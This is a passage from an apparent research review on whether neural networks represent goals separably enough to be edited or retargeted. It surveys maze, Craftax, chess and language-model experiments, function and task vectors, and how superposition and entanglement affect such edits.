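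The corner goal stayed in place after these edits. To influence the two goals separately, the researchers recorded how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, and when they extended the maze further towards the top right. Subtracting the cheese pattern made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the corner pattern drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. The two effective edits also worked when applied together. The two motives are therefore at least partly separable from each other.

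The study was about goals, and it leaves open whether the network searches for a route or follows learned rules about corridors.

### Goal weights in Craftax

Sokoban and the mazes give an agent few possible goals. Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, gives it many more, because the player has to fight monsters, gather materials and make tools to earn a series of achievements. In the blog post *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush, who had led the probing work on Sokoban, describes looking for changeable goals in a transformer that had learned to play Craftax. The project was a small-scale attempt to "retarget the search", as Wentworth had proposed.

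Bush first trained probes on the agent's activations to recover the goal it was currently pursuing. They were very accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation. A player's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next, so a probe could be accurate without using anything the agent had computed. Bush also tried to steer the agent with the directions that the probes had learned, but this didn't make it pursue other goals. In Sokoban, by contrast, probes on the agent's activations had been more accurate than probes on the observation, and steering had worked. The agent here may still represent its goals in some other form, because the probes could find only linear representations of goals that Bush had thought to look for.

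His second method changed the agent's weights. He trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding it for only one thing, such as killing cows, and penalising changes to its weights. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01 to 1%) was enough to make the original agent do as well at the new task as the retrained one.

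Bush doesn't interpret this as a goal module. Different goals involved different sets of weights, and he found no common set that could be redirected to any chosen goal. The method strengthened goals the agent had already acquired in training, with no obvious way to add an arbitrary new one. He thinks the edits probably strengthened immediate reactions, such as attacking a cow when one is in view, and he compares these to shards. He describes the agent as having partly retargetable reflexes, with no sign of long-range reasoning that could be aimed at a new goal.

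The small number of changed weights is also less surprising given that the extra training penalizes changes. Anyone using this method must first retrain a copy of the agent on the new goal, which is much more work than writing a new target into a variable.

### A language model distracted by a key

The fourth agent is GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that Arghal and colleagues asked to walk to a marked square in grids presented as text. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

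The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of the agent's moves were not on a shortest path, but 75% of those went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% on the same grids without it.

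Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions in the prompt didn't fully suppress this association. If so, the bias toward the key is one of those that a goal input doesn't remove. It is weak, and it wouldn't show up in a grid without a key.

There is some evidence that the agent has a world model. The probes that recovered the goal square identified about 70 to 75% of all squares correctly, though they often missed walls. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if this decoded map had been accurate, which suggests that many errors came from poor information about the grid and not from a different goal. But on an open grid two of the four moves are often optimal, so a slightly wrong map will make some errors look correct by chance. Overall, the decoded map also predicted the agent's moves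 slightly less well than the real grid did (about 83% compared with 87%).

The researchers also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves all at once. Before the model wrote any reasoning, they recovered the first move 41.5% of the time and all of the first five moves 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because routes often repeat the same move. After the model wrote its reasoning, its next move was easier to decode (66.5%), but its later moves and the map were harder to recover. Some of the planning may therefore take place in the written reasoning, where anyone can read it, while the activations hold a rough plan beforehand and the next move afterwards.

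Moving the goal square in the text gives this agent a new target, so its goal is separable as an input. Editing the agent's activations didn't reveal a separable goal inside the network.

### Look-ahead in chess can lose to other preferences

There is also evidence from chess, a harder problem than Sokoban, with more complex rules and an opponent. The engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate search program, but the network can also choose a move by itself after processing the board once. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't.

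Leela has separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers changed a detail of each position so that a different move was best, then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. Suppose the best line is a knight move, a reply, and a rook move that gives checkmate. The activations for the square where the rook would land had an unusually large influence on whether Leela played the knight move. Replacing only those activations in one layer typically reduced the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Leela also has a component that carries information from the rook's future square to the knight's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, had a comparable effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the rook move 92% of the time.

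Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela looks ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. When two lines of play were promising, interfering with the squares of one often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it was comparing them. But the components involved depended on features of the position, such as whether the opponent recaptured on the same square or checkmate was near. Leela's look-ahead may therefore be less uniform than the Sokoban agent's.

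Leela sometimes finds a good line but doesn't play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network would have chosen had it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output didn't, even though look-ahead was working normally. The right move was usually a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move. In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one it played.

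Leela's later layers put more weight on safety, such as reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues edited one late layer to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a more ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The preference for safety is therefore partly separable from the look-ahead, but it usually helps Leela win and is not a competing goal.

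This complicates Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search. Someone who found Leela's look-ahead and gave it a new target would still have to deal with later layers that can override its output. Like Stockfish's evaluation heuristics, those layers are fitted to winning.

### Planning ahead in language models

In language models, the simplest plans concern words that the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen count a future word as planned only if some internal representation causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Being able to decode the future word from inside the model is not enough, since a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has very predictable output but no need to plan.

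One test asks the model to complete a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer, "accountant", needs "an" before it, so a model has to represent the noun before it writes the article to choose the right one. Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The model with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and features representing "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Deleting such features made "an" less likely. Strengthening them corrected many failures, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which were worse at the task. This suggests that those smaller models had part of the mechanism but could not yet use it reliably.

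Planning one word ahead is modest compared with the result Hanna and Ameisen were following up, which concerned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku selected "rabbit" as a rhyme and then wrote the second line to lead to it. When researchers changed the representation of the planned word, both the rhyme and the words before it changed. The Qwen-3 models showed much less of this planning. The larger ones found a rhyme more than half the time, but even they didn't shape the line in advance to fit it.

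Other follow-ups also had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits in other language models that resemble Haiku's, with weaker planning in small models. In *Where's the Plan?*, the coming rhyme could be decoded at the end of the first line in all three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information to write the second line.

When a model plans a rhyme, the planned word is a replaceable target. If researchers substitute another word, the model uses the same ability to write a sensible line that leads to the new one. This supports Wentworth's idea that planners need to accept many subgoals. But the target lasts for only one line, and replacing it doesn't affect why the model is writing a rhyming poem.

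### What changes with scale, and what small agents can't show

Larger models also did better when Hanna and Ameisen pushed Qwen-3 models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, though the ability to prepare for the word improved more slowly with size than the ability to produce it. In *Where's the Plan?*, information about the rhyme became easier to decode as models grew, in all three model families. Bush and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training when they examined their Sokoban agent at intervals over its first 50 million steps. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its internal plans had become clear.

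These trends concern the planner, and none of these experiments measured whether the objective becomes easier to replace as a network grows. A better planner could just as well be more closely fitted to the goals it was trained on. To find out, researchers would have to make the same kind of goal edit in models of several sizes and compare how competently each pursued the new goal.

The small agents also lacked the conditions under which Wentworth expects a changeable objective. The Sokoban agent needed long plans but had only one objective. The Craftax agent had many things to do, but it could often tell what to do next from its immediate surroundings. A fairer test would need an agent with many objectives that each require a long plan. The agent also couldn't receive its goal as an input, because it would then have less need to store one.

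Grid games also make plans easier to find. Taufeeque and colleagues could recognise a path in the Sokoban network because its activations line up with the board. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained the same way. A plan for writing a program or running a business has no obvious layout to compare with the activations. Researchers looking for a goal in such a system must first guess how the system represents it. As the Craftax probes showed, a failed search could mean that the goal isn't there or that they guessed wrong.

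## Do language models represent the task separately from the means of doing it?

A language model needs some representation of its wider task, such as writing poetry or translating a word, as well as of short-lived targets such as a planned rhyme. It can often infer a task from a few examples in its prompt and apply it to a new case without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2023, two groups found they could extract a representation of the task from such a prompt and use it to make the model do the same task in other prompts.

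### How to make a function vector

Given the prompt "hot: cold, up: down, day: night, tall:", a capable model will continue with "short". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the model's activations that makes it give the opposite.

They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged its activations at the last position of many antonym prompts, then added this average to the activations for a prompt that contained a new word and no examples. At the best layers, the model then sometimes gave the right antonym, for instance in 24.3% of cases at layer 12.

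They got a more effective vector by finding the attention heads that carry information about the task:

1. For each head, they averaged its output at the last position over many antonym prompts.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might read "hot: night, up: cold, day: down, tall:". This made the model less likely to answer "short".
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of "short" rose. If it went from 10% to 16%, the head's effect would be 6 points.
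4. They did this for every head on many tasks and selected the 10 heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect.

The function vector for antonyms is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts:

v<sub>antonym</sub> = Σ<sub>h</sub> ā<sub>h</sub>,

where ā<sub>h</sub> is the average output of head h. To use it, they added v<sub>antonym</sub> to the activations at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

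Across six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities, function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only words that the model got right when it had ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, the antonym vector raised how often it produced the word's antonym from 0% to 61%.

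The same ten heads served all the tasks, and only their outputs differed. Similarly, the planner agent's target variable stays in one place while its contents change. Thomas Bush found nothing like this in his Craftax agent.

The vector doesn't seem to contain the answers. It had little effect in late layers, so Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers further computation instead of adding directly to the output. Converting the antonym vector into words gave "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", among others. But with a new vector built to match the antonym vector's top 100 words, the model was right only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% with the original, so the original carries more than a list of related words.

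Function vectors can sometimes be combined. For example, one task is to name the capital of the last country in a list. Todd and colleagues made a vector for this task by adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first item", then subtracting the vector for "copy the first item". GPT-J was right 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the task. The same method failed when the task was to give the antonym of the last word in a list, with an accuracy of 7%.

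Finding the heads by replacing their outputs one at a time takes a lot of computation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) presents a method that takes less computation, which selects the heads whose output on a task differs most from their usual output.

### Two kinds of task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler procedure. Their prompts had the form "hot → cold, up → down, plum →". They copied the activations at the final arrow from a middle layer and used them to replace the activations at the arrow in a new prompt without examples, such as "tall →". "Plum" was a dummy word, so the copied activations couldn't contain the answer to the new question. On 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples.

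These in-context task vectors can also override the examples in a prompt. When Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of naming the next letter of the alphabet but inserted the vector for capitalizing a letter, the model capitalized the letter 77% of the time.

The name "task vector" had already been used for something quite different. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained a model further on a task and subtracted its old weights from its new ones:

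τ = θ<sub>after</sub> − θ<sub>before</sub>.

Adding τ to the original weights gives the retrained model, and subtracting it should make the model worse at the task. Unlike a function vector, which affects one run of the model, τ changes how the model responds to every prompt.

This makes weight-difference vectors look more like a way to change a lasting disposition. When Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model, the share of its outputs that were toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. But the same operation can remove skills. Subtracting vectors for eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, reduced an image model's accuracy on those tasks by an average of 45.8 percentage points. A weight difference contains whatever training changed, which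 may be what the model is inclined to do, what it can do, or both.

Weight-difference vectors can also interfere with each other. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), models given the vectors for several tasks at once kept 77% to 91% of the accuracy of models trained separately for each task. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) reports that current ways of combining these vectors fall short of separate training.

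### Task representations that appear just before the answer

If a function vector were a lasting record of the model's task, we would expect to find it throughout the prompt and the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The prompts marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:".

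After at least one complete example, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at any of these markers. But for most tasks, inserting the activations into a new prompt transferred the task only when they came from the colon just before an answer. Activations from the other markers almost never produced right answers.

The effect of the transferred task also tended to weaken as the output went on. Li and colleagues gave the models prompts that required several answers in a row, such as the antonyms of three words. In some cases the vector worked for the whole output, but in others it worked only for the first word. The effect weakened most when each word required a different task. The vector then represented only the first task, and information about the later ones appeared at the commas between answers.

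On two tasks that required counting colours or fruits in a short list, the vectors recovered less than half the accuracy the models had with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks depend on information spread over several positions or layers. They usually changed one layer at one position, so a method that changed several at once might transfer more. Even so, their results make it unlikely that one stable vector represents the task from beginning to end.

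### What one vector can't express

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why some tasks don't transfer. It proposes that an in-context task vector acts like a single example blended from the examples in the original prompt.

The simplified transformers in this analysis treat a task as a matrix W that turns the vector for a question, x, into the vector for its answer, y. With only one example, (x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>), the model's estimate of W is proportional to y<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>, so the output is a multiple of y<sub>1</sub> whatever the question is.

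A task that goes both ways, such as changing "a" to "A" and "B" to "b", requires Wx = y and Wy = x. Both outputs are multiples of y<sub>1</sub>, so x must equal cy for some number c. Then y = Wx = cWy = cx = c<sup>2</sup>y, so c must be 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks the model can do are therefore copying a word (y = x) and reversing its direction (y = −x).

Dong and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-7B. With a task vector, the model was right 91% of the time when it only had to change lower case to upper case, and 99% when it only had to do the reverse. When it had to do both, its accuracy was 55%, because it produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. With ten examples in the prompt, it made no mistakes. The vectors did much better on copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), as the theory predicts if opposites point in roughly opposite directions. So antonyms, the usual illustration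 of function vectors, are easier than most tasks.

The theory explains the failures better than the successes. Taken literally, a matrix of this kind couldn't give different capitals for different countries. Real models with a task vector can, so they must be doing something more complicated. Also, the limit is for a single vector. Adding a vector at every arrow in the prompt slightly improved accuracy on two-way tasks in a larger model that already had some examples.

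Vectors also work less well on tasks that depend on sentence structure. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested models on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". Among the cases models got right with examples, the right vector let them pick out the word "not" 80 to 90% of the time, but the words that "not" applies to only 0 to 50% of the time.

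### Vectors whose effects are hard to read

Decoding can find task information that has no effect when transferred, and it can miss information that does have an effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task and model, Nadaf made a vector by subtracting the average activations without examples from the average activations with them. Adding the vector produced an accuracy above 10%, a low bar, in 68 of the 72 combinations of task and model.

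Nadaf then checked whether each model's earlier layers already contained the answer by applying the model's final output step to them, a technique called the logit lens. In 10 of the 68 successful cases, the right answer was hardly ever among the top ten words at any layer. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital 88% of the time with the vector, but the logit lens found it at most 5.6% of the time. A more flexible probe recovered the answers in 5 of the 10 cases.

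Some of the gap is unsurprising, because these measurements came from prompts without the vector, when the model often wasn't going to give the right answer. But for capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens still revealed almost none of the answers after Nadaf added the vector. In one of the Mistral models, by contrast, adding a vector for the colours of objects raised the share of answers the logit lens revealed from about 1% to 92%.

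Most of the vectors also produced meaningless words when Nadaf decoded them directly, even some with accuracies above 90%. If a network stored an objective in a similar form, researchers could miss it when decoding activations into words, even though changing it would change the network's behaviour.

### Heads that name the task

Other task representations are easy to read. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found attention heads, which they call lexical task heads, whose outputs decode to words that describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave words related to "cities" when the task was to name a capital and words related to "companies" when it was to name a product's maker.

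A different group of heads retrieves the answer, such as "Tokyo". When the researchers strengthened the output of the lexical task heads, more of the retrieval heads produced the right answer, and some prompts that had failed began to work. This is some of the most direct evidence that a language model can represent a task separately from the means of doing it.

Yang and colleagues treat lexical task heads as a different mechanism from function vectors. On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a given task were active both when the prompt described the task and when it gave examples. Function vectors depend more on the style of prompt. Davidson and colleagues found in 2025 that function vectors extracted from instructions come from a mostly different set of heads than those extracted from examples.

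Across 17 tasks, activating the lexical task heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the models' performance, so these heads are only part of how a model represents its task. Editing one representation of the task might leave another in place, as happened when Mini and colleagues edited their maze network's representation of the cheese's location.

Representations of different tasks can also compete. One prompt paired Siri with Apple, then the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, and asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended task was to name the maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". Prompts like this activated the "country" heads more strongly and the "maker" heads less strongly.

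### Familiar tasks and new ones

A vector that selects a task the model already knows is less useful for retargeting than one that can specify a new task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) studied this difference in small transformers trained from scratch. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of rolls of a loaded die, and the network had to predict the next roll without being told which die it was.

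For dice that were common in training, the network's activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per die. The weights roughly matched the probability of each die given the rolls so far. With three dice, if the rolls make the probabilities 70%, 20% and 10%, the task part of the activations is about

0.7θ<sub>1</sub> + 0.2θ<sub>2</sub> + 0.1θ<sub>3</sub>.

When the researchers replaced these weights with others, the network's predictions moved towards those for the new mixture. So the network can select or blend dice it knows, but it cannot represent an arbitrary new die by changing the weights in this mixture.

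Networks trained on many different dice could also make predictions about new ones, and they used a different part of their activations for these than for familiar dice. Suppressing the directions for the familiar dice ruined predictions about those dice but removed only 12% of the network's gain from context on new ones. Suppressing another set of directions, nearly at right angles to the first, removed 96% of the gain on new dice and 4% of the gain on familiar ones.

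Activations in 12 pretrained language models showed a broadly similar pattern, but Yan and colleagues didn't edit those models to test it. If it holds there too, editing the vectors for familiar tasks would be more like selecting a different learned response than giving a planner a new goal.

In another experiment, a network read random numbers with a long sequence of balanced brackets hidden among them. Its activations encoded the whole sequence of brackets so far and never converged to a compact task vector. An agent whose next step depends on a long history might not have a stable task vector either.

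There is little sign that any of this changes consistently with model size. Function vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples to 57.5% in GPT-J, 57.1% in GPT-NeoX, which has over three times as many parameters, and 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. Li and colleagues found similar results at all three sizes of Gemma. In the small transformers, the ability to handle new tasks depended mainly on the amount of training data per task, and making the network wider only delayed that ability.

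### Whether these vectors are evidence of a standing objective

The vectors show that ordinary training on text can produce an internal variable that specifies what to do, which other parts of the network then use. Changing this variable leaves much of the model's knowledge usable. This is evidence that what a network is doing can sometimes be separated from how it does it. If a model developed a standing objective, the objective might use the same mechanism to set the current task. The coding experiment by Sen Sharma and colleagues suggests that similar representations exist for the steps of longer programs.

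But the task in these experiments comes from the prompt. A function vector is a compressed version of the prompt's examples, so it is closer to an internal copy of a goal input than to an objective that stays the same when the prompt changes.

The usual methods would also tend to miss a standing objective. Suppose a model's activations are t + o, where t depends on the task and o represents an objective that is always present. If we subtract its activations on one task from those on another, we get

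(t<sub>1</sub> + o) − (t<sub>2</sub> + o) = t<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>2</sub>,

and the objective disappears. Nadaf's method involves a subtraction like this, and Yan and colleagues subtract the average over all tasks. Not finding an objective with these methods is therefore not evidence that there isn't one.

Function vectors also don't rank outcomes, as an objective must. The antonym vector makes a model write "short" after "tall", but it contains no information about whether one antonym is better than two plurals. An objective would also have to make the model try another way of producing an antonym if something prevented it from writing one, and there is no evidence that the vector does this.

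The tasks are also very simple, and most need only a one-word answer. *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) studied six such tasks in six models. Along a few directions in the models' activations, the activation for the answer was close to a weighted sum of the activations for the question and for the punctuation between the question and the answer. If models do these tasks in large part by simple addition, the separation between a task and the means of doing it may reveal little about planning.

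In this research, a persona is the closest thing to a standing disposition. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements that one of three personas might make. As the number of statements grew, the weight on the correct persona's vector rose from one third to 0.95. A persona could influence many different tasks, as an objective would. However, this persona also came from the prompt, and the researchers didn't test whether changing those weights changed the model's behaviour.

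### An experiment on a long-running agent

To close this gap, an experiment would need an agent whose objective is known but isn't stated in its prompt. Researchers could train two copies of the same language model to run a simulated shop for several hundred steps. One copy would be rewarded for profit and the other for wasting as little food as possible, but both would receive the same instruction, to run the shop.

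The researchers could then record both copies' activations in identical situations and subtract one average from the other. Because the copies have different objectives, the subtraction would no longer cancel the objectives out. The researchers could add the resulting vector to the profit-seeking copy's activations and let it run the shop with the same prompt as before.

If the vector changed the objective, this copy should start to avoid waste, including when a supplier closes and the copy has to find a method that neither copy used in training. Its choices between outcomes should also change, for example between earning $50 and saving three crates of fruit. Its predictions of each action's results should stay the same. The researchers would need to compare the vector's effect with the effects of random vectors of the same size and of a plain instruction to avoid waste.

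They should also test how long the change lasts. If they had to add the vector again at the start of every subtask, it would probably be setting a series of short-term tasks, like the vectors Li and colleagues studied. A single small change to the weights that worked for the whole run and under many different prompts would be much better evidence of a separable objective. To show that the objective was retargetable, they would have to use the same part of the network to set one that neither copy had trained on, such as keeping the shelves full.

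A failure would be harder to interpret, because the objective could be spread over many layers or take a form that one vector can't represent. Even a success would involve an objective that researchers deliberately trained into the model, which might be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

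## Do superposition and entanglement rule out a separable goal?

Adding a function vector to a language model's activations can change its task, even though the same activations carry thousands of other things. Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated features. Whether changing a goal disturbs the other features that use its neurons depends on how the features share those neurons.

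### More features than dimensions

A feature is something a network tracks, such as whether a text is in French. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in the space of their activations. Directions at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two of them.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, by using directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

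The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, the readings for the five features are therefore

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

The network can subtract 0.31 from each reading and set anything negative to zero. If only feature 1 is active, this leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, their readings fall to 0.19 and feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.62. After the subtraction, the network recovers only feature 2, which wasn't active. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, features 1 and 3 coincide only 1% of the time, so the network loses less accuracy from this mistake than it would from dropping features altogether.

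Larger networks have much more room for directions that barely overlap. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096 = 1/64, or 0.016. Elhage and colleagues were very unsure how much of what they found in toy networks would apply to real ones.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to calculate new features from the ones it stores. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it outputs more features than it has neurons. Computing features this way is harder than storing them. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the number of features that a layer of m neurons can store grows exponentially with m. But if a network of fixed depth must be able to compute any task in certain families of logical tasks,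 the maximum number of outputs grows slightly more slowly than m<sup>2</sup>.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) shows that training can find such solutions. A small network with 50 neurons had to apply a simple function to each of 100 inputs. When training minimised the squared error, the network learned only half of the functions. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well.

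In the second case, Shi and colleagues report that each function used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When they moved one function's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output moved to the second function in every pair they tested. So functions can share nearly all their neurons and still be causally separable, at least when they are this simple.

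### Spread out, overlapping or entangled

The grid agent that stores p + g and p − g has a distributed representation of its goal, meaning one spread over several neurons. The directions for p and g are still at right angles, so an experimenter can change the goal g without changing p.

A goal can also overlap with other features and remain separable. Suppose the goal's direction is (1, 0), and the direction for a fact about the world, such as whether a door is locked, is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, far larger than for random directions in a large network. Later layers obtain each value by taking the dot product of the activations and a readout vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that a feature interferes with another only if its direction overlaps with the other's readout. If the readout for the door is (0, 1.25),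 it gives 1 for the door's direction and 0 for the goal's. Someone can then change the goal without affecting what the network computes about the door.

Suppose instead that the readouts are the same as the directions. Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises the goal's reading by 1, but it also raises the door's by 0.6. If the experimenter adds (1, −0.75), the goal's reading still rises by 1, but the door's doesn't change, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.

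In general, a correction like this exists unless the goal's readout is a weighted sum of the readouts the experimenter wants to protect. With 4,096 dimensions, the experimenter can protect up to 4,095 readouts exactly. A network in superposition may have far more features than that, in which case some of their readouts will change, but the changes can be small.

Entanglement is different, because changing one function unavoidably changes another. Suppose the grid has five possible arrangements of walls, and each arrangement determines where the mark is. An agent could store the arrangement as a single number and use it both to choose its destination and to predict where the walls are. If we change the number from 2 to 4, the agent heads for a new square, but it also steers around walls that aren't there and bumps into ones that are. The goal and the map are read from the same number, so no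 correction to the edit can change one without the other. Rewiring the later layers could separate them, but that is no longer a small change. The Sokoban agent's preference for short paths is a real example of something similar, because it comes from the weights that build every plan.

Of these arrangements, only entanglement rules out a causally separable goal.

### When small overlaps add up

Small overlaps can still spoil an intervention. Suppose a later layer treats the door as locked if its reading is above 0.5. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, an edit as strong as an ordinary feature typically moves this reading by 0.016, which rarely matters. An edit 32 times as strong typically moves it by 0.5, which can change whether the layer treats the door as locked.

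Changing many features at once has a similar effect. If a new goal requires changes to 1,000 features, their random overlaps partly cancel, but they still typically add up to √1000 × 0.016 ≈ 0.5. If the overlaps all have the same sign, 32 features are enough to reach that total. Garg and colleagues prove that if a network has to read every feature linearly with k of them active at once, the number of dimensions it needs grows almost as fast as k<sup>2</sup>. With non-linear readouts, the number grows only roughly in proportion to k.

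Features in real networks aren't random either. In some toy models, features that tend to occur together end up in clusters. An AI with the goal of curing patients might store that goal close to its knowledge of diseases, so a careless edit to the goal could do the most damage to the knowledge most closely related to it. Even if the damage caused only rare errors, they would add up over a long task.

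The pentagon gives one reason to expect less interference with goals than with other features. Superposition works well for features that are rarely active, whereas an agent's current target matters at every step. If the target varies, we might therefore expect training to give it dimensions of its own. But this argument doesn't apply to an objective that never changes, because training can build it into the weights.

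### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) looks for entanglement in the weights by comparing two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. The first was bred on Picbreeder, a website where each image came from a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. Visitors chose the images they liked, and the site randomly changed the networks behind them to make the next generation.

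The researchers converted the skull network into an ordinary layered one without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers but random initial weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' images look identical.

The only input is a position, so any neuron's activations can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained network, most pictures are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output.

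Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, while the image remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole image. The results were similar for pictures of a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, whereas individual weights in the trained one often changed the stem, body and colour together.

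A rotation can make a well-organised network look tangled, so the researchers also examined the activations along other axes and changed the weights in random directions. The difference remained in these tests and when the trained networks used a more standard type of neuron.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* calls the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The paper argues that good performance is therefore not evidence of well-organised internal representations.

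Fracture and entanglement are separate problems for someone trying to change a goal. If the goal is fractured, an edit may miss some of the copies, as probably happened with the cheese in the maze network, but editing all of them would still work. If the goal is entangled with knowledge, even an edit that reaches every copy will damage that knowledge.

### How far the comparison reaches

These networks are tiny, and each produces only one image. Gradient descent trained one towards a fixed image, while the other evolved on Picbreeder with no set objective. People chose which of its ancestors to keep, and those ancestors became symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull. The comparison therefore doesn't show that gradient descent caused the difference between the networks. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed image also produced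 bloated networks.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the images. Changing the weights of a network from this experiment that drew a skull changed the image fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls. But no weight corresponded neatly to a mouth or an eye.

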